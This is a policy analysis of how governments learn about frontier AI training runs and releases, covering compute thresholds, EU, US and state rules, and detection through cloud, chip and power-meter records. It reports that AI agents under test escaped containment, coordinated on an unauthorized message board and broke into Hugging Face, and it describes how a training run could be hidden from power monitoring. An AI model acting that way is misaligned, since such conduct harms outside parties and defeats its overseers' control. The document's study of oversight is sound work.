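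If pre-training uses 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10^25, each is below the Commerce proposal's threshold of 10^26, but the total exceeds it. The proposal counted fine-tuning as training but applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", which left room to argue that these were two runs. The EU Act counts the cumulative total, and its preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in that total.

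The cumulative count closes one gap but reduces the government's advance warning. A developer may decide on the extra reinforcement learning only after seeing how pre-training went, so the duty to notify could first arise months after the main run started. If the developer keeps updating a model after release, the total could cross the threshold when customers are already using the model.

Modifications by other companies are even harder to handle. If a start-up uses 10^22 operations to adapt a published model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, a rule that counts the original training would require the start-up to notify, along with thousands of others that had done the same. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the modifier as a new provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, here about 6.7 × 10^25. Treasury's current outbound rules instead cover companies that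 make a "substantial modification" to someone else's model. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026), the proposal would extend them to companies that only build a tool around the model to increase what it can do.

The one-third rule is easy to apply, but smaller modifications can matter too. For example, a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

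### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can come close to the stronger one on many tasks at a fraction of the cost, because somebody has already paid to train the stronger one.

By a rough calculation, this falls far below the threshold. Producing a token, a fragment of a word, takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and training on a token takes about six. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters produces a trillion tokens, it uses 2 × 10^23 operations. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.2 × 10^23. The total is 3.2 × 10^23, about a thirtieth of the EU threshold, even when the compute used to generate the data is included, as the EU requires. The total would cross the threshold only if it also included the compute that trained the teacher.

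If the same company trains both models, this may not matter much, since the authority already knows about the teacher. The case is harder when a competitor collects the teacher's answers through an ordinary customer account. The competitor never controlled the teacher and may not know how much compute was used to train it, so a rule that counted that compute toward the competitor's total would be nearly impossible to obey.

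### A run that crosses the threshold midway

Suppose a smaller developer has 2,900 chips that together perform 10^23 operations a day. It starts a training run on March 1 and plans to stop after 90 days, at 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. On May 24 the results look good, and it decides to continue until late June. The total will pass the threshold on June 8, but under Article 52 the notice is due by June 7, two weeks after its decision.

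The Commission would learn of the run one day before it crossed the threshold, instead of before it started. The developer has done nothing wrong. But a company can benefit from leaving its plans vague, because "it becomes known" depends on what the company has decided. A lower threshold for reporting planned runs would reduce the problem. A developer that had to report any planned run above, say, half the current threshold would have notified the Commission in February. Measurement is also imprecise. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent, so a run estimated at 9 × 10^24 could actually use 1.17 × 10^25.

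### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had found it more effective to expand reinforcement learning on a smaller model than to pre-train a larger one.

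A threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. Epoch relied on outside estimates because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, and it expected the pattern to be temporary, as the title indicates. Both models were almost certainly above 10^25, so the EU threshold would have covered both. The example is strong evidence against using compute to rank models near the frontier, but much weaker evidence against using it to decide which developers have to send a notice.

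Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a related problem. A model can do better by using more compute on each answer, and a training-compute threshold does not count that compute. Two customers could get quite different capabilities from the same weights, depending on how much they pay per question.

### Why regulators chose compute

Despite these cases, compute is the only measure that a developer can estimate before training starts. Capability tests require a trained model. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how long the developer trained the model, and the model's intended use can change after release. Compute also costs money, which keeps small developers out of the duty without a written exemption. Using compute leaves evidence such as chips, electricity bills and cloud invoices.

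In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute should serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself decide what a developer must do about them. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues took a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). A notification duty fits that role well because, if the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses only some staff time, whereas a ban at the same threshold would end the project.

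Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so a fixed compute threshold is likely to fail. The strongest support for her view is how quickly training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

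At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have taken about 4 × 10^24 three years later, below the EU threshold. The slowest rate in the range gives about 1.7 × 10^25, and the fastest about 7 × 10^23. The study measured general language performance up to 2023, not the ability to help with a weapon, but a government worried about particular capabilities still has to revise its threshold over time.

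### Lower thresholds

The obvious reply is to lower the compute threshold, and the government could handle the extra notices, at least for a while. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. If an official spent a week on each notice, 306 notices would take about six years of one person's time, and they would arrive over several years. CFIUS handled more than 306 filings in 2025 alone.

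Anyone with $139,000 could cross a threshold of 10^23. That threshold would cover the distilled model in the example, but also many university projects and company tools that pose no danger. The order's approach of setting a lower threshold only for biological data is better targeted because it ties the lower number to a particular risk.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run so far. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which an agency could easily handle, but it would miss some risks as it rose. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so after a competitor has trained one with 10^28, yet the next developer to train an equivalent model wouldn't have to report it. A moving threshold makes sense if the government wants to follow the frontier, but a fixed or falling one is better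 if it fears a specific capability.

An agency should be able to change whatever threshold it chooses. The 2023 order told Commerce to update its conditions regularly, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without a new law. This power helps only if the agency uses it promptly, which Commerce did not do with model weights.

### Counting developers' money

Another reply is to consider the developer as well as the run, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 does. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

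Revenue is easy to check because companies already account for it, but a revenue test can miss a start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a very large model before it has sold anything. Spending on AI research is a better measure of what a developer could build, and Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed triggers of that kind in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that rules should apply to the company because the risks come from all of its activity and are hard to measure by looking at a single model. Such a test would cover OpenAI for GPT-5 regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

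Even if a company's spending determines whether it is covered, a notification duty must still define the event to report. The duty could require companies above the spending level to report each planned run over 10^25 operations, including reinforcement learning on an earlier model, and to estimate the total before starting. A developer of that size would have little trouble counting the operations, and officials would not have to argue about whether two training stages were one run.

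Companies can hide spending in affiliates, so the spending test would need ownership rules like those CFIUS uses to add together related investors' stakes. The test would also miss a small company that distils a strong model on a few dozen chips, because such a company has too little compute and too small a budget to attract attention. The government could learn that the company's model was dangerous only by testing it after it was built.

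## Notifying the government before a model is released

Officials can test a finished model, which they cannot do while a developer is still planning it. Notice before release would therefore give the government better information than notice of a training run, but it would arrive later, by an amount that depends on what the law counts as a release.

### Four grades of release

Developers rarely release a new model to everyone at once. Employees use it first, to write code, run tests and help build its successor. A few outside partners may get access next, as when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, through an early-access programme in spring 2026. The developer may then open the model to the public, and some developers also publish the weights.

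| Grade | Who can run the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and automated systems | Access, but not anything the model has already done outside the company |
| Selected partners | A short list of organisations | Access, by closing a few accounts |
| General access | Anyone who signs up | Access, at the expense of customers who rely on the model |
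| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing |

Suppose the developer in the previous section, whose training run ended on June 28, gives the model to partners on September 1 and to all customers on October 1. If the law requires 30 days' notice before general access, officials learn of the model on September 1, the day the partners start using it. If the law requires 30 days' notice before partner access, they learn of it on August 2. Either way, employees will have been using the model for at least five weeks by then.

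### What the June 2026 order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers whose models cross a threshold on that benchmark. The order calls such a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency share responsibility for the framework.

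The benchmark measures what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. A small distilled model that is good at hacking could qualify even if its developer used little compute. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a pathogen.

Developers also cannot apply the test themselves. Parties to a foreign investment can look up the export control lists, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that AI developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold. The order lets developers ask the government about a model under development. Asking tells officials that the model exists, so much of the notification happens before anyone decides whether the framework applies.

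Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a published test would show hostile governments which capabilities worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score low. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

A developer with a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. In the example, the government's access would start no earlier than August 2. The order does not penalize a developer that declines.

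In May, Trump had postponed signing an earlier draft that set the period at 90 days. In the example, a 90-day period ending on September 1 would have begun on June 3, before the training run had finished. To give officials 90 days with the finished model, the developer would have had to hold it back from partners until September 26. CBS News reported that Trump said he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and that the White House never released the draft.

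Accounts of the earlier versions differ. The legal publication Lawfare reported that the May draft already contained the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cited reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Both accounts could be right if the mandatory version came first. Officials argued for weeks over how compulsory the programme should be.

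### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) interprets this as ending talk of an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, but notes that such a regulator would need a government benchmark as its foundation.

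The clause only prevents agencies from using this section of the order to create a licence. They keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not win a lawsuit by relying on section 3(c) alone.

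The clause also does not mention notification. A notification requirement would still let a developer release a model without permission, so an agency with authority from another law could impose one without contradicting section 3(c). The order creates no such duty, and its emphasis on voluntary cooperation suggests this administration would not want one.

### The framework since August

On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish it. Companies had commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the document at the meeting, so even the invited firms are working largely from memory.

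Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The government must keep any model it receives in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. A month later, a source told Axios that officials had in effect defined the covered models by telling industry "you know what I mean".

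A secret framework may work for three or four companies that talk to the White House every week, but it works badly for a firm deciding for the first time whether its model is powerful enough to mention. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know whether it restricts developers from sharing models with foreign governments. CFIUS lawyers still disagree about who must file, even though the CFIUS rules are published and include worked examples.

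The framework excludes open models, which would seem to need advance notice most because their release is irreversible. The administration has reasons for the exclusion. American companies compete with increasingly capable Chinese open models, which Washington cannot review before release, so any delay would affect only the American ones. An open model that is less capable than the best closed ones may also add little new risk. That last argument would weaken if an open model became the most capable, but the exclusion would still apply.

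Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This saves reviewers from testing an early version that the developer will change. But under the order, the 30 days run back from release to partners. If companies count back from public release instead, the review in the example would not start until September 1, after the model had left the company.

The administration has pursued a separate agreement on companies' internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration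 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported commitments do not include telling the government about a coming release.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of voluntary

The first public test came before the framework existed. On June 25, 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies the next day and to everyone on July 9.

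Accounts differ on the most important fact about those 13 days, which is whether the government could reject a customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI sent names, officials gave feedback, and customers needed clearance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees. He also complained publicly about the government "picking the customers", which suggests that officials were doing more than receiving a list.

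The White House says it has not approved any release. When a source told Axios in July that OpenAI had a "green light" for general release, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. The official also said all testing and meetings were voluntary.

That is legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. But the company had a strong reason to wait, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies agreed. Twelve days earlier, Lutnick had sent the export control letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

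A rough calculation shows why a company might agree. Suppose each day of delay costs OpenAI one unit, so that complying costs at most 13. If it refused, Commerce might restrict the model after launch, with probability *p*. Suppose the restrictions would last 18 days, as Anthropic's did, and cost three units a day, since losing a model that customers already depend on costs more than launching it late. Refusing then costs 54*p* on average, and complying is cheaper if *p* is above 24 percent. The multiplier of three is invented, and OpenAI could not have known how long either interruption would last. But with Anthropic's models already offline, a one-in-four chance of restriction would not have seemed far-fetched.

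Other evidence weakens the claim that OpenAI acted out of fear. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, although GPT-5.6 had not reached the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety policy. But Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the phasing was at least partly the government's idea.

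The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every later developer. The Center leans left, but the charge has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, objected that this informal licensing has no consistent rules.

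The order also has defenders who reject mandatory review. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed its voluntary and phased approach, and Altman posted that it "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved of keeping the review voluntary, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that it could still become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

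OpenAI objected more specifically to government control of access as the "long-term default". Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", and the company wanted a repeatable process for future releases. A developer can consistently support notice and testing while opposing a government veto over its customers. OpenAI's preferred arrangement is close to a notification duty, but it would be voluntary.

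The GPT-5.6 case shows how the administration behaved when it had no settled process. The August framework may have made the administration's requests more predictable, but outsiders cannot check because the document is secret.

### What the bills in Congress would require

Several bills would require some form of reporting. Few would require a developer to notify the government before releasing a model, though supporters often describe all of the bills as oversight of new models.

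Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did.

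The bill stops short of a licence, because a developer must take part in the testing but need not pass. It is more demanding than a notification duty, because the department could ask for the model's weights. Its weak point is that officials have to know a model exists before they can request anything, and the bill relies on the duty to take part instead of a filing with a fixed deadline. If the department's requests were slow or open-ended, a developer might also be unsure whether it had complied and could go ahead with the release, whereas CFIUS has to answer a declaration within 30 days.

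The sponsors want powerful systems to be tested independently before they spread, and they want evidence Congress can use to write permanent rules. Opponents of mandatory review, including many in the industry, argue that it would slow American companies but not their foreign rivals. A testing programme with a deadline for the government would partly address that objection.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In November 2026 Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand safety incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that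 help build new models with little human involvement.

None of those changes requires notice before a release. The last one does cover models that a developer uses only internally, since a company could automate its research for months without selling the system that does it.

Two other federal bills follow a similar pattern. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 relies on transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident. Some of the administration's critics want to go further. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically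 risky models.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 56 Democratic senators all voting to override, a compulsory notification law that Trump opposed would still need 11 Republican senators.

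### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it makes the model available to others. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

This is a published disclosure with no waiting period, so California's officials get the report when everyone else does, which may be the morning of the launch. The Act also requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. Few other governments have a right to be told about internal use.

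New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register starting in November 2026. The state will not learn of an upcoming release from registration alone. The Act also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

| Rule or proposal | Main duty | Would the government hear before a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 and its framework | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days | Only if the developer volunteers |
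| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing | Probably, through the testing |
| FRONTIER Act, reported changes | Incident reports, disclosure and audits | Not under those changes |
| California | Publish a report by the time of release | Not necessarily |
| New York | Register and report incidents | No |

### The Hugging Face breach

All these triggers assume that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when outsiders can use it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions such as running code. Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages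 on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been breached. OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the breach, according to its technical report on the incident.

A duty to notify before release would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not released them. The White House framework was not ready, and even a finished version probably would not have covered the agents, because officials were soon to ask for models close to release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might have brought federal testers in earlier, but its ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

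Incident reporting fits the case better, but existing state laws don't cover it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. California's definition of an incident includes the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also includes harm from catastrophic risks, which the Act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The secret message board comes closest to that kind of deception, but a lawyer could dispute nearly every part of the comparison.

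Axios found that the White House framework also has no process for publicly reporting such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but, as with its training notice, it is unclear whether that duty covers a model the developer has not yet put on the European market.

### Should internal use trigger a notice?

The breach is the strongest evidence for triggering the notice requirement before release. While only employees have access to a capable model, it can still harm outsiders, or a spy can steal its weights. It can also speed up work on its successor, which may be the developer's most important use of it. If only release triggers the requirement, a company that keeps its best model to itself never has to notify the government.

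The event that triggers a report is harder to define for internal use than for release. A release has a date, as does the signing of a foreign investment, but internal use begins gradually, as engineers try out unfinished versions of a model, perhaps dozens of them, during training. If developers had to report every version, officials would receive many notices about models that no longer exist. If they had to report only dangerous versions, they would first have to test for danger, and a test can itself cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents caused damage during one.

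The law could instead require notice before a model gets tools that can reach external computers. That rule would not have required notice before the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and OpenAI would have had no reason to think it was giving them outside access.

A better trigger might be the first test of dangerous capabilities on any model above a compute threshold. Large developers plan such tests and keep records of them, so the date can be established. The notice could describe how the developer will isolate the model and name an emergency contact. An official who read it on July 10 might have asked about the isolation, though few agencies have staff who could judge the answer. A notification duty would not have let the official stop the test.

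The notice would have been more useful on July 16. With a list of the developers then testing capable hacking agents, officials could have called each one that day, while Hugging Face was still trying to identify its attacker. OpenAI did not make the connection itself until July 20, and a call might have helped it do so sooner.

Developers could fairly object that such a list would be worth stealing, since it would show rivals and foreign governments which developers had built which models. CFIUS handles comparable secrets under a law that restricts disclosure, and an AI notice would need similar protection. Developers could also object to the burden, but one that already runs these tests would need to write only a few pages for each. The more serious worry is that officials would use the notice to demand changes or delays, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests they might. A legal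 limit on what the receiving agency may do with a notice would reduce that risk, but it would not bind other agencies with powers of their own.

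## Finding training runs and releases that were never reported

An agency that relies only on notices won't learn of a training run whose developer didn't send one. Treasury has a team that looks for unfiled deals, screening thousands of transactions a year and questioning the parties to a few dozen. The nearest equivalent for AI is in the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission impose the duties for systemic-risk models on a developer that never notified the Commission.

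### Designating a model that nobody notified

Article 52 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, covers models that were never reported. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody notified it about, it may designate the model on its own initiative. The developer can ask for a reassessment only six months after the designation and with new evidence.

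The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is supposed to watch for such models. Its scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also send it a "qualified alert". According to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*), these alerts supplement the AI Office's own monitoring.

Suppose a panel member reads a technical paper and suspects that the model it describes took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, three times the EU threshold, and that its developer never filed a notice. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the expert needs a simple majority of the panel to send an alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must give a contact at the developer and explain the facts and reasons. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to act on it or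 close it, but the office can ask for more information before that period starts. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and can then demand documents, evaluate the model or require the developer to take measures.

The panel is better placed to judge evidence than to find it. To get documents from a developer, a third of its members (20 of 60) must agree, they must show that they can't do the task without the documents, and the AI Office can still refuse. The regulation provides payment for tasks that the AI Office requests from experts, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Treasury's case officers, by contrast, are employed to search for deals.

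The Commission's powers are much stronger once it suspects a particular developer. It can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, including a record of the compute used in training. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can also require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

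### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, which the Commission did not name.

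On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (source for her remarks: ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The scientific panel contributed to the questions, which covered every case of a model breaching containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The Commission reported no alert or designation in its account of that November 23 meeting.

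As far as is publicly known, the European Commission has used its powers only on developers it already knew. It may also have little reach over a model that a developer keeps to itself. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the AI Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that view, the Commission could do nothing about an unreported internal model before then.

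The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Global Rules After the Midterms* summarises an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute use. To do that, officials would need information from sources other than the developer.

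### One run and the traces it leaves

The example run from the section on training notices used 29,000 chips from March 1 to June 28 and reached 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer decided on the run on February 1, gave the model to partners on September 1 and released it on October 1. Suppose the developer rented the chips from a cloud company that had bought them a year earlier. The dates below are rough, and most assume the agency already has access to the source.

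| Source | Earliest useful date | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | About a year before training | Who bought 29,000 chips | Who will use them |
| Satellite images and power supply | Several months before training | A large new site | Whether it does AI work |
| Cloud booking | February | The customer, the number of chips and the dates | What the customer computes |
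| Employee tip | February 1 | The plan itself | Whether the employee is right |
| Power meter at the site | March 1 or 2 | A large training job | Whose job it is and its total size |
| Model card | September 1 or October 1 | Whatever the developer publishes | Often the compute |
| Outside estimate | Some weeks after October 1 | A rough total | Whether the total was just above or below a threshold |

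### Cloud customer records

A cloud company knows who its customer is and how many chips the customer has reserved. Large runs need chips reserved in advance, so the reservation usually gives earlier warning than any measurement of the run. In January 2024, Commerce proposed rules on foreigners' training runs under the 2023 executive order, which would also have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities.

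The company generally doesn't know how many operations a customer performs, but it knows how many chip-hours it bills. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second, a chip needs about 28 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a customer who has booked less than that can't have crossed it on those chips. The example run takes about 84 million chip-hours, because the chips average 40 percent of their peak and the run continues past the threshold. A duty to report every customer above 28 million chip-hours would be easy to apply without looking at the customer's work. It would also cover customers who use the chips to serve a finished model to the public, so officials would have to ask them what the chips were used for.

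The customer could answer with records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry in which data-centre operators log their workloads to show that most of their chip-hours did not go to a large training run. For the example's 84 million chip-hours, an operator would have to account for about two thirds to rule out a run of 10^26 operations, and about 97 percent to rule out a run of 10^25.

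Inspectors could check the records by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If all jobs were the same size and an operator falsely labelled a third of them, a random sample of ten would miss every false label only 1.7 percent of the time. If the operator had hidden a run just above 10^25 in 3.3 percent of the jobs, ten checks would miss it 71 percent of the time, and inspectors would need about 90 checks to reduce that to 5 percent.

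Cloud records omit the training runs that some of the largest developers, such as Google, carry out in their own data centres. An agency would have to require these developers to keep the same records as cloud providers.

### Chip sales

Few companies make chips suited to large training runs, so their sales records are a quick way to identify big buyers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres also need many other specialised components, and that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden sites.

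Chip sales records give the earliest warning of a possible training run, but also the least specific. A cloud company that buys 29,000 chips may rent them to one developer for four months or to a thousand customers for four years. The records also show only the first buyer, and chips are easy to resell. Tracking each chip from factory to data centre, which the same paper calls chain-of-custody verification, would help with resale but not with rental.

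### Power and satellite images

If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the example run needs about 41 megawatts (MW). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. An agency could start with a list of that length. But a chip factory, a paper mill or a large hospital campus can also draw a constant 10 MW, and the traffic between chips during training stays on the site's internal network. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can show large sites with heavy cooling and are most useful for choosing which sites to inspect.

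A meter on a site's power supply could help find unreported training runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in the rhythm of a site's power use. During a large run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in step. Power use is much less regular when the chips are answering customers' requests. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The paper instead uses the Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that finds the most plausible path of a drifting signal.

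On simulated data, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more often than a billing meter. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at that rate a site with no training run would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows and keep the false-alarm rate for a whole run at 0.1 percent.

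They also tested eight ways to hide a run, and only one, greatly varying the amount of work between pauses, worked well. Its strongest form hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, this method also took 93 percent more compute to train the model equally well. If that held at full scale, hiding a run of 10^26 operations would add about $129 million to a rental bill of $139 million.

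That condition is far from certain, since the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters. The researchers simulated the power data because they had no measurements from a real facility. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm, and other work with a regular cycle could set off a false alarm. Researchers have reached 97 or 98 percent accuracy with sensors on or next to real chips, but Kimpson and colleagues report that the on-chip method's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

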